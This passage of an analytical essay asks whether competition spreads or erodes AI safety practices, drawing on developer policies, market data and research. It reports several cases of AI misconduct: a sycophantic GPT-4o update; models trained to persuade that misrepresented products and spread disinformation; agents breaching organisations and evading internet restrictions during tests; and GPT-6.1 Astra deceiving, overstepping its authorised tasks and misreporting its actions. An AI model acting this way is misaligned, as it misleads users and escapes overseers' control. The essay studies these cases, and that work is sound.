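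The last piece of evidence comes from a laboratory game in Paris. In each of 19 rounds, players received €10 and could put any part of it into a pot shared with one partner, who changed every round. Each euro in the pot grew to €1.50, but the contributor got back only 75 cents of that, so a selfish player would give nothing. The median contribution started at around €2 and ended well below €1. Other players received their pot only if their pair had contributed at least as much as a rival pair. Their median contribution started just below €5 and stayed above €6 for most of the game. Afterwards, 67% of them gave a trusting answer, against 51% of the players without competition (p = 0.011). *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports a similar jump in contributions, in an experiment where competition between groups was only as strong as competition within them.

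These results make it plausible that competition between firms encourages cooperation inside them, but they are much weaker evidence that cooperative firms outcompete others. The data don't record whether firms with more trusting workers grew faster, so they can't show whether the between-firm component is positive or negative. In a footnote, Francois and colleagues list three ways cultural group selection can work: successful groups grow or displace others, less successful groups imitate them, or people migrate and take on local norms. Only the first is selection between firms in the sense of the Price equation. The German workers changed their own attitudes after a move, which is closer to revision.

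The psychologist Oliver Scott Curry doubted that the study had anything to do with group selection. In a comment reproduced in Darwinian Business' *Cultural group selection in the workplace* (2018), he pointed out that virtually all theories of cooperation predict that people will cooperate more when they benefit more from it. The laboratory game partly supports him. Under the competitive rule, a player who expects everyone else to contribute the full €10 loses the whole pot by holding anything back, so even a selfish player would contribute.

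The bigger difficulty for AI safety is that a safety filter mostly protects people outside the company. Cooperation among colleagues, by contrast, helps the firm that employs them, so competition between firms can reward it directly.

### The race to the top

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has hoped since at least 2023 that safety could spread through the industry by example. That year it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules that tie stricter safeguards to more capable models. It hoped that other developers would introduce similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or inform laws. Reviewing the policy two and a half years later, Anthropic (2026) describes a "race to the top" in which companies are "incentivized to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards".

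According to another version of the argument, a developer with a good safety record wins customers who fear an embarrassing failure, attracts researchers who care about the risks, and gains influence over standards and laws. With more revenue and better staff, it then outgrows its careless rivals. Market evidence is needed to tell whether safety does bring in customers and revenue.

The argument has two versions, which people often conflate. In one, a safer developer gains share, which adds to the between-developer component even if no rival changes anything. In the other, rivals revise their practices to copy the safer developer, which need not outgrow them.

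In the 80/20 example, overall coverage would jump from 50% to 80% if B copied A's practices at the start and matched its coverage, whereas A's faster growth alone never brings the total above 59%. But the two developers would then grow at the same rate, so the between-developer component would be zero and nothing would offset selection inside them. Overall coverage would fall from 80% to 78.8% in the first period. A developer that wants its safety practices copied must therefore be willing to give up the market share that those practices might have won.

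As evidence of copying, Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of it announcing its own, and that some companies have since built filters like its own against biological weapons. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, an outside assessment, concludes that the policy was probably a substantial catalyst for others. Timing alone can't show how much of this was imitation, because many companies also signed the Seoul commitments, an international pledge that required them to write such a policy. A published framework is also only a promise, and the trait that matters is what a developer does to its models.

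Anthropic reports failures as well. It had hoped that its capability thresholds would create agreement about the risks, but its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed one. It found that it could maintain its current safeguards alone at a reasonable cost, but that some of the later ones might be impossible without collective action. In February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate from the policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's reason, which is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

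Here the company best known for the race to the top makes the pessimists' argument about growth. The two positions are compatible if which one holds depends on how much a practice hurts a developer's ability to compete. A filter that slows a product slightly may lose less business than a good reputation brings in, while a pause of several months could drop a developer from among the leaders. The hopeful view is thus more convincing for practices that do little competitive harm than for the more damaging ones that the most dangerous systems may need.

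Copying can also lower safety. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, says the new policy commits Anthropic to imitate safer rivals by matching a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and it can put them in place at a similar cost. But GovAI also worries that other companies will use the update as an excuse. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, notes that the policy had always allowed for weakening key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. A leader whose commitments depend on its rivals can set off a race to the top, but it can also weaken its own safeguards when theirs are weaker.

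### A simulation with group boundaries

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, simulated a conflict between levels of selection in how people use AI for creative work. Some people don't use it. Others use it as a "complement", asking for suggestions but producing most of the work themselves, and the rest use it as a "substitute" that produces most of the work for them.

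In each generation, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person in their group. Most fall short, but results vary, and occasionally a learner surpasses that person, so the next generation has someone better to learn from. AI reduces both the average shortfall and the variation, and substitute use reduces them more than complement use does. Substitute use therefore helps individuals immediately but slows the group's progress. In one comparison, complement use cut the shortfall by 20% and the variation by 5%, while substitute use cut both by 50%. The substitute population was ahead at first, but the complement population overtook it after 18 generations.

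People also copy each other's way of using AI. Each person meets another at random, and the more skilled the other person is, the more likely they are to be copied. In a single mixed population, using AI as a substitute takes over. To see whether groups could prevent this, the researchers divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups. At first, nobody in one group used AI, 10% of another used it as a complement, and 10% of the third used it as a substitute. Each person meets someone from their own group with probability $G_1$, and otherwise meets someone from the whole population.

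In a single run with $G_1$ at 0.85, complement use spread through all three groups. With $G_1$ at zero, substitute use won. But when Zhong and colleagues repeated the simulation 100 times at each of several values of $G_1$, with somewhat different settings for the effects of AI, complement use prevailed only above about 0.9. At that value, with three groups of equal size, about one meeting in 15 is with a member of another group. In the model, then, the growth of groups with more complement use can offset losses inside them, but only if members rarely meet people from other groups.

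The groups in the simulation never grow or shrink. Strategies spread between groups only when people copy them, so all of the change is revision in the terms used here. The simulation shows how a practice that puts individuals at a disadvantage can spread by imitation once its benefit to the group has had time to build up, which supports the copying version of the race to the top. It provides no evidence that safer developers gain market share.

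A market of AI developers may also fail to meet several of the model's assumptions. In the model, a group that preserves variation benefits by becoming more skilled, whereas the benefits of a costly safety practice go largely to outsiders. The model's groups also start with different strategies, while developers hire from the same pool of researchers and may start out much alike. And the advantage of complement use takes many generations to appear. If developers believe that a large prize is close, as in the race models, a careful company may fall behind before it benefits from its restraint. Zhong and colleagues also caution that the learning model they build on lacks strong empirical validation.

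The assumption of boundaries between groups is the hardest to apply to AI developers, because they watch each other's releases closely and researchers move between them. Zhong and colleagues recommend preserving the boundaries between organizations so that different ways of using AI can compete. But boundaries that keep careless practices out of a safe company also stop its rivals from learning from it. If $G_1$ were 1, complement use could never spread beyond the group in which it began.

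## Whether safety practices lose ground inside developers, and why

The pessimists and the hopeful disagree about selection between developers, but both expect burdensome safety practices to lose ground inside them. Boudry and Friederich give a reason to doubt this in *The Selfish Machine*. They argue that AI development resembles animal breeding, in which people decide which animals reproduce. If so, managers decide whether a safety practice spreads or disappears inside a company, and competition won't necessarily make them want less of it.

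### Breeding under human direction

Hendrycks expects natural selection to make AI systems selfish. In their reply, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions of variation, retention and differential fitness. Dogs meet them too, but breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds became meek and obedient as a result. Boudry and Friederich conclude that we can't predict from the three conditions alone which traits will spread. They think Hendrycks's prediction depends on blind selection, a narrower process in which nobody does the choosing.

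Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and feral if the animals have escaped that control. By this test, today's AI systems are domesticated. People decided to build and release GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 copying itself and competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit, which would put such systems at a disadvantage.

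They add that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the standard biological case, traits pass from parents to offspring with small random changes. AI development is further from this case because companies borrow ideas from each other, redesign whole systems at once, and have some understanding of what a change will do.

Breeding AI systems selectively does not by itself make them safe, as Boudry and Friederich point out. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. The outcome depends on what the breeders want and what they can observe in the systems. Developers understand the inner workings of their models poorly, but breeders before modern genetics were in much the same position, and their crops sometimes turned poisonous. Boudry and Friederich also note that flying became safer in a competitive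 industry because passengers, regulators and courts all rewarded safety. They concede that AI may be harder to regulate, since it has many uses and many ways to fail.

The paper is about the traits of AI systems, but applying it to company practices is reasonable, since a manager has more control over whether a filter is on than over whether a model is deceitful. A manager's decision can still be a form of selection, as a breeder's is. Suppose a company has one version of a product with a safety check and one without. If a manager decides to move all users to the version without the check, the company's average use of the check falls through selection. If the manager instead decides to switch the check off in a version that stays in use, the average falls through revision.

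A company could also lose a safety practice without intending to, by repeatedly choosing the product its users like best. This would resemble what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which breeders keep favoring certain animals and end up changing the breed. He distinguished it from methodical selection, in which breeders aim at a particular result.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI came close to this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Avoiding flattery counts here as a safety practice that carries a disadvantage if it protects people who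 come for advice but makes them like the product less.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, scores that make some kinds of answer more likely and others less. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

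Before the launch, automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it and no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

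The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, after watching early usage and feedback, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Selection within the developer happened here at two points. During training, answers that users rated highly became more likely. At launch, OpenAI chose between two versions of its model and picked the more flattering one because users approved of it. Nobody at the company was trying to produce flattery. The expert testers were in a position to stop it, which is the kind of check the breeding view relies on, but the company gave their impressions less weight than the user test.

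Whether the Price equation counts the launch as selection or revision depends on the choice of unit. If 5% of users had the new version during the test, and restraint scores 1 in the old version and 0 in the new one, the full launch lowers average restraint from 0.95 to 0. The whole fall is selection if the two versions count as separate units, and revision if ChatGPT counts as one continuing product. Treating the versions as separate makes more sense here, because they ran side by side and OpenAI chose between them. The result also depends on the period, since a comparison of the start of April with the start of May would show no change.

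The case is limited evidence because OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test and the episode lasted only a few days. The two versions also differed in several ways, so users may have liked the fresher data and tolerated the flattery.

OpenAI then revised its safety practices upward. It committed to adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Previously, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop releases. If the company keeps to the new rule, user approval will select less strongly against restraint.

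### Training for an audience

OpenAI noticed the problem and reversed course. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked at what can happen when nobody notices and corrects such a problem. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience with sales pitches for electronics from Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The audience was a third language model, GPT-4o mini, playing 20 different people.

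For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages and the audience picked one. El and Zou used two training methods. One trained the model on the winning message and discarded the loser. The other, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of both messages. Afterwards, the trained model competed with its untrained version on new material, and another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for deception and other harms. The results for text feedback were:

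| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
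| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also became more common, rising from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Encouragement of harmful behavior on social media rose too, but stayed below 2%. These increases occurred even though the models were instructed to be truthful. In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of the reported 78.

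Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, and the figure barely varied when El and Zou repeated the check. Llama's rise in misrepresentation is far less certain, because the rate was the same before and after training in two of the three checks. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method with the larger gain in sales raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

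The link between winning and deceiving also varies. Llama became more engaging on social media while producing less disinformation. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but sold hardly any better, so audience approval is a poor explanation for that rise. A direct test would count how often the deceptive message in a pair won, since selection on the messages depends on that.

El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography. The models again became more persuasive. Misrepresentation and populism rose by up to about a fifth on average, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly. Real people who were shown pairs of product descriptions also preferred the trained Llama model's, in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). But they were judging which description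 would make them more likely to buy, and had not received a product that failed to match it. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, may punish fabrication.

For a company, the size of the effect would depend heavily on how it responded to such results. Suppose, in a calculation that uses El and Zou's figures but is not theirs, that a company wrote half of its sales pitches with the untrained Llama model and half with the trained one, then shifted the work in proportion to their win rates. The share of pitches with misrepresentation would rise from 2.44% to 2.46%. If the company instead gave all the work to the model with the higher win rate, the share would rise to 2.60%, an increase about eight times as large. A launch decision can therefore completely replace one version with another even when users only slightly prefer the new one. The people in charge protect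 a safety practice only if they consider something besides the win rate.

El and Zou ran into one such protection when they tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI's system rejected the job because it concerned elections. They found no comparable barrier to training models for sales or for attention on social media. A safeguard that covers only some uses of a company's models provides the variation that within-developer selection needs. If the uncovered uses grow faster, the safeguard will cover a smaller share of the company's business even if no one weakens it.

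### The retreat from promises to pause

A promise to pause development covers the whole company, so it can't vary between products. If the promise becomes weaker, the company must have revised it.

Anthropic made its promise in 2023. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic's safety levels implicitly required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable.

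Anthropic's commitment always had an exception, which GovAI says grew over time. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

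Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) turned this exception into the main structure. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fit two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their own safety, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. It also promises to match a single competitor's better safeguard, but that doesn't necessarily involve a delay.

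GovAI describes the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if others didn't follow. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if others do, or if it is clearly ahead. If every leading developer adopted the same wording and none had a clear lead, the industry's level of safeguards would persist, whether strong or weak, because each developer would be matching the others.

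Other developers have moved in the same direction. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". The reviewers relied mostly on public documents and company disclosures, and several of them share the institute's concerns. If they are right, these changes would lower the industry's average level of commitment even if none of the four developers gained or lost customers.

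An analyst who scores developers on their written commitments will find a clear fall in 2026, but scoring them on the safeguards they use will show a smaller fall or none. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including its filters against chemical and biological weapons. It gave up a promise about future measures, and GovAI had already thought it unlikely that the company would really pause. The old promise may even have done some harm. Because crossing a danger threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one.

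Anthropic justified the change by describing what would happen if it paused alone, but said that this situation had not yet arisen. It was therefore responding to an expected loss, like the managers in the pessimists' argument, and the change did not require any careful developer to shrink first.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* helps explain why the filters survived and the promise did not. Some developers care about safety but are in a hurry, perhaps because they fear what a rival would do with the lead. Others care less but make concessions to worried staff, up to some limit. Both will tend to keep the measures that add the most safety for the burden they impose, so a filter that imposes little burden survives and a long pause doesn't. But Redwood Research warns that this reasoning fails when the pressure comes from people with other priorities,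 such as regulators, the public or poorly informed employees. The developer then chooses whatever satisfies them, so a measure can survive because it is easy to explain or verify, even if it does little good.

### Stricter practice

Some revisions have also strengthened safety practices. Anthropic says its policy forced it to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. To meet its own standard, it developed more accurate filters for dangerous requests and answers, and it put the full set of safeguards into effect in May 2025. These measures spread inside the company because it had set itself a rule. Anthropic gives no indication that products with the filters were outselling products without them.

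The clearest cases of developers strengthening their safety practices came in the summer of 2026, after accidents. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind of training until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

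Anthropic also slightly reversed its retreat that month. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where its specific commitments don't apply, which is much weaker than promising to pause. Anthropic dates this addition to April and calls it mostly a clarification.

Reports and reviews take staff time and can embarrass a company, but they lower the risk to others only if somebody acts on them. An index that added as many points for the new reports as it subtracted for the weaker promise would show no change at Anthropic in 2026, although the company had strengthened its policy in one respect and weakened it in another.

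### Records that would separate selection from revision

The GPT-4o launch is the only one of these cases in which a real developer replaced a more restrained version with a less restrained one because users seemed to prefer it, and OpenAI reversed the change within days. El and Zou produced a similar effect in small models with a simulated audience. The weaker promises, the new filters and the Risk Reports are all examples of revision. The public evidence for revision, in both directions, is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a steady loss through selection inside developers. But it is also biased toward revision, because companies announce policy changes and rarely announce that one product team has grown at the expense of another.

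Records of computing power would help most. An analyst needs to know how much each team or product received at the start and end of a period, and how much of its work a safety practice covered at both times. Suppose a developer gives 60 units of computing power to a chatbot, with 90% coverage, and 40 units to a coding agent, with 50% coverage. A year later the chatbot is unchanged, but the coding agent has 90 units and 40% coverage. Average coverage, weighted by computing power, has fallen from 74% to 60%. If only the computing power had changed, the average would have been 66%. Selection therefore accounts for 8 of the 14 percentage points lost, and revision of the practice within the coding agent accounts for the other 6. The company's managers might know only about the loss from revision, since nobody had to decide on the loss from selection.

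To detect selection among candidate models, a company would need launch records that include each candidate's safety results, its scores with users, and the decision to release, change or drop it. If candidates with a safety practice repeatedly lost to otherwise similar candidates without it, that would be selection against the practice. If reviewers usually sent a candidate back and its makers then added or removed the practice, the change would count as revision. OpenAI's launch process already produces most of this information. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant development and deployment decisions, so there should be records of those decisions too.

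Promotions are harder to interpret. A manager who skips safety checks may ship products sooner, win promotion and take charge of more people, who then work the same way. If the units are managers, weighted by team size, the growth of this manager's team counts as selection. Other managers may also see who gets promoted and start skipping checks, which counts as revising their practice. To separate selection from revision, the company would have to record how each manager worked before and after the promotion, and whether the people who joined the team changed their habits.

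Anthropic may soon have much of the data needed to tell whether its less careful projects are growing faster than its careful ones. In February 2026, it set a goal of keeping a comprehensive, central record of all its critical AI development activities, which it wants to search for security threats and for worrying behavior by people or AI systems. That record could be combined with figures on computing power and usage to make the comparison.

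## Whether safer developers grow faster

Developers keep most of their internal records private, but outsiders can see much of their growth. A costly safety practice might speed up growth by winning over business customers, consumers, governments, investors or staff, and it might spare a developer the cost of accidents. It might also deter any of these groups.

Buyers' statements about safety are weak evidence that safer developers grow faster, because a company may tell a survey that safety matters to it and then sign with whichever supplier's model writes the best code. A preference for safety adds to a developer's growth only if people act on it. Two events in 2026 came close to testing whether they do, because each time a developer publicly gave something up for safety on a known date.

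### The Pentagon dispute

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon. Claude was the first model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

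On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated the company a supply chain risk, which Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) describes as a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. The designation required military contractors to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic. Anthropic warned that it could lose billions of dollars in business, as Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reports.

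The courts have since split over the designation. A federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless" and that the government had imposed it in retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, made under a different rule, by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

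The refusal fits the definition of a costly safety practice unusually well, since most of the people it protects are neither Anthropic's customers nor its staff. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for it, and Anthropic lost business over its restrictions even though Claude was the best model available for the job. A Pentagon official conceded that rival models were "just behind" for specialized government work.

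The contract was small for Anthropic. Quartz puts the company's annual revenue pace at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and at a reported $20 billion by early March, so the contract's full value would have been 1% of a year's revenue. The threat to Anthropic's business with contractors was larger, but the injunction came only four weeks after the designation, so the episode can't show how much a lasting ban that broad would have slowed Anthropic's growth.

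### Downloads and subscriptions after the dispute

Consumers seemed to reward the refusal immediately. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States on 28 February, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Some people on social media called for a boycott of ChatGPT because OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) linked Claude's rise to that boycott.

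But Claude had been rising in the app rankings for weeks. Digiday cites figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that put it 131st among free iPhone apps in the US on 30 January and in the top 20 for most of February. A download is stronger evidence than a post calling for a boycott, but it is free, and a chart position doesn't show how many people stayed or later paid. Users' motives are also unclear. Some may have wanted limits on military AI, while others may simply have disliked the Trump administration and would have supported any company that opposed it.

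Business customers provide better evidence because they pay. Ramp, which handles expenses for American businesses, publishes the share of its customers that pay each AI developer. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reports that 24.4% paid Anthropic in February, up 4.9 percentage points from January. Nearly all of February came before the designation. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that the share was 34.4% by April, up 3.8 points from March. The March share was therefore 30.6%, up 6.2 points from February.

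March was Anthropic's best month of the three, as one would expect if the dispute had attracted customers, but the average gain over March and April was 5.0 points, almost exactly the gain in February. Neither the blacklisting nor the public sympathy changed Anthropic's growth among businesses enough to stand out from an already steep trend. OpenAI's share fell by 2.9 points in April, nearly twice its 1.5-point fall in February, which was then a record. That would fit a slow boycott by businesses, but the decline began before they had a reason to boycott OpenAI.

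A business can also object to a developer without leaving it. In an analysis from 11 February, Ramp (2026) found that about 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and that each company lost around 4% of its business customers a month. Most of Anthropic's growth came from OpenAI customers who added Anthropic as a second supplier. A firm that moved half of its work from ChatGPT to Claude in protest would still count as a customer of both, so its protest would not appear in these shares.

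The shares also depend on how Ramp counts. Ramp changed its method in June. Using the new method, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) reported that 41.0% of businesses had paid Anthropic in May, up 2.5 points from April, and 39.5% had paid OpenAI, down 0.1. These figures imply that OpenAI led by about a point in April, although the old method had put Anthropic two points ahead. An analyst who joined the two series would mistake the change in method for growth.

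### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September, it said it had shelved the release because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model deceived more than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

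"For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI wanted a model that would not give up when a task became difficult, but a more persistent model was also more likely to continue without permission.

This decision partly protected OpenAI's own customers. A business that gives an AI agent a long project wants an honest account of what the agent did, and might well have abandoned a model that didn't provide one. The shelving is therefore a less clear example than Anthropic's refusal of a practice that mainly helps outsiders.

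Ramp's figures under its new method cover the months before and after the decision. The May figures are those above. The June figures come from Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), July's from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis*, September's from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, and October's from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026). The August figures are approximations worked back from the September changes. The last column is OpenAI's change minus Anthropic's.

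| 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Monthly change (points) | Businesses paying OpenAI | Monthly change (points) | OpenAI relative to Anthropic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41.0% | +2.5 | 39.5% | −0.1 | −2.6 |
| June | 42.4% | +1.4 | 39.5% | −0.1 | −1.5 |
| July | 43.5% | +1.1 | 39.7% | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| August | 43.5% | 0.0 | 39.5% | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| September | 43.8% | +0.3 | 40.6% | +1.1 | +0.9 |
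| October | 44.8% | +1.1 | 40.6% | 0.0 | −1.1 |

OpenAI gained on Anthropic in September and lost ground in October, but it had lost more ground in May and June. September was the unusual month, and it was also when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the shelved model's predecessor. The change from September to October therefore doesn't, on its own, show that the shelving hurt OpenAI.

However, business spending on tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for heavy use, rose 2.1% from September to October for OpenAI and only 0.5% for Anthropic. By this measure, OpenAI grew faster than Anthropic in the first full month after it gave up a release for safety reasons.

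One month is too short to tell whether this decision harmed OpenAI. Customers did not lose a product they were already using, so any harm would build up slowly, as rivals released better models and OpenAI had nothing new to compete with them. Later losses will also be hard to attribute to this decision alone, because a few days before it, OpenAI had stopped both training its most capable models and running them with tools until it had further precautions in place. It did so after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions.

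### When buyers pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) presents a theoretical model that helps explain which kinds of safety the market should reward. In it, one provider sells access to its AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. The AI lowers each agency's costs, but a chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking damages the agency's reputation or earns it a fine. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training. The provider invests first, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then add whatever safety training they want before competing for customers.

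The cost to firm $i$ of each unit it sells is

$$c_i = a + \frac{b}{(k_i + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

Here $k_i$ is the amount of safety data the firm collects and $n$ is the amount the provider collects. The exponent $\rho$, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because they suit the firm's task less well. The constant $a$ is the cost that would remain with perfect training, $b$ is the extra cost of imperfect training, and $\beta$ determines how quickly more data reduce that extra cost. A firm keeps adding data until the next piece costs as much as it saves. If each piece costs $\lambda$, the firm brings the total in the bracket up to

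$$k_m = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

where $A$ is the amount of profit the firm loses when its unit cost rises. If the provider has already done this much or more, the firm adds nothing.

Competition has two opposing effects on the firms' investment, both through $A$. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, which makes safety more worthwhile. But a firm with more rivals sells less, so it gains less from a saving on each sale.

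Suppose that $\beta$ is 1, the firms' products are halfway between unrelated and identical, and the provider contributes little. The formulas then imply that two competing firms would each invest 15% more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. Ten competing firms would each invest twice as much as would maximize it, because much of what each gains comes at the others' expense. But each of the ten would invest a third less than each of the two. Competition therefore raises each firm's safety investment compared with coordination, but a larger number of competitors lowers it. Making the products more alike lowers investment at first and then raises it.

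Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are providers in this model, and providers have weaker incentives. A provider bears no accident costs and profits from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model. It has to bargain with them over that extra value, so it gets only part of it (half, with subscription fees and equal bargaining power). The firms would collectively gain by paying for more safety, but each negotiates alone, so the provider may invest too little even for the industry's own good. Its incentive grows with the number of firms it serves, because they all benefit from the same training. With enough firms, the provider does all of the safety training, and the entry of more firms then increases the total amount.

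Tsoy argues that rival providers would lower the fees without changing the amount of safety, as long as firms find it hard to switch. That condition may not hold, since Kharazian, in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, calls the cost of switching between the two companies' coding tools minimal. If customers can switch freely in Tsoy's model, providers compete on price until they earn no profit from serving them, and then leave the market until only one remains.

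In the basic version of the model, all the firms are identical and choose the same level of safety, so the average changes only if firms revise their safety levels. Tsoy also works out a version in which firms have different production costs. Firms with lower costs sell more, and they invest more in safety because the resulting saving applies to more sales. Large firms can therefore be the safest even if safety did not make them large.

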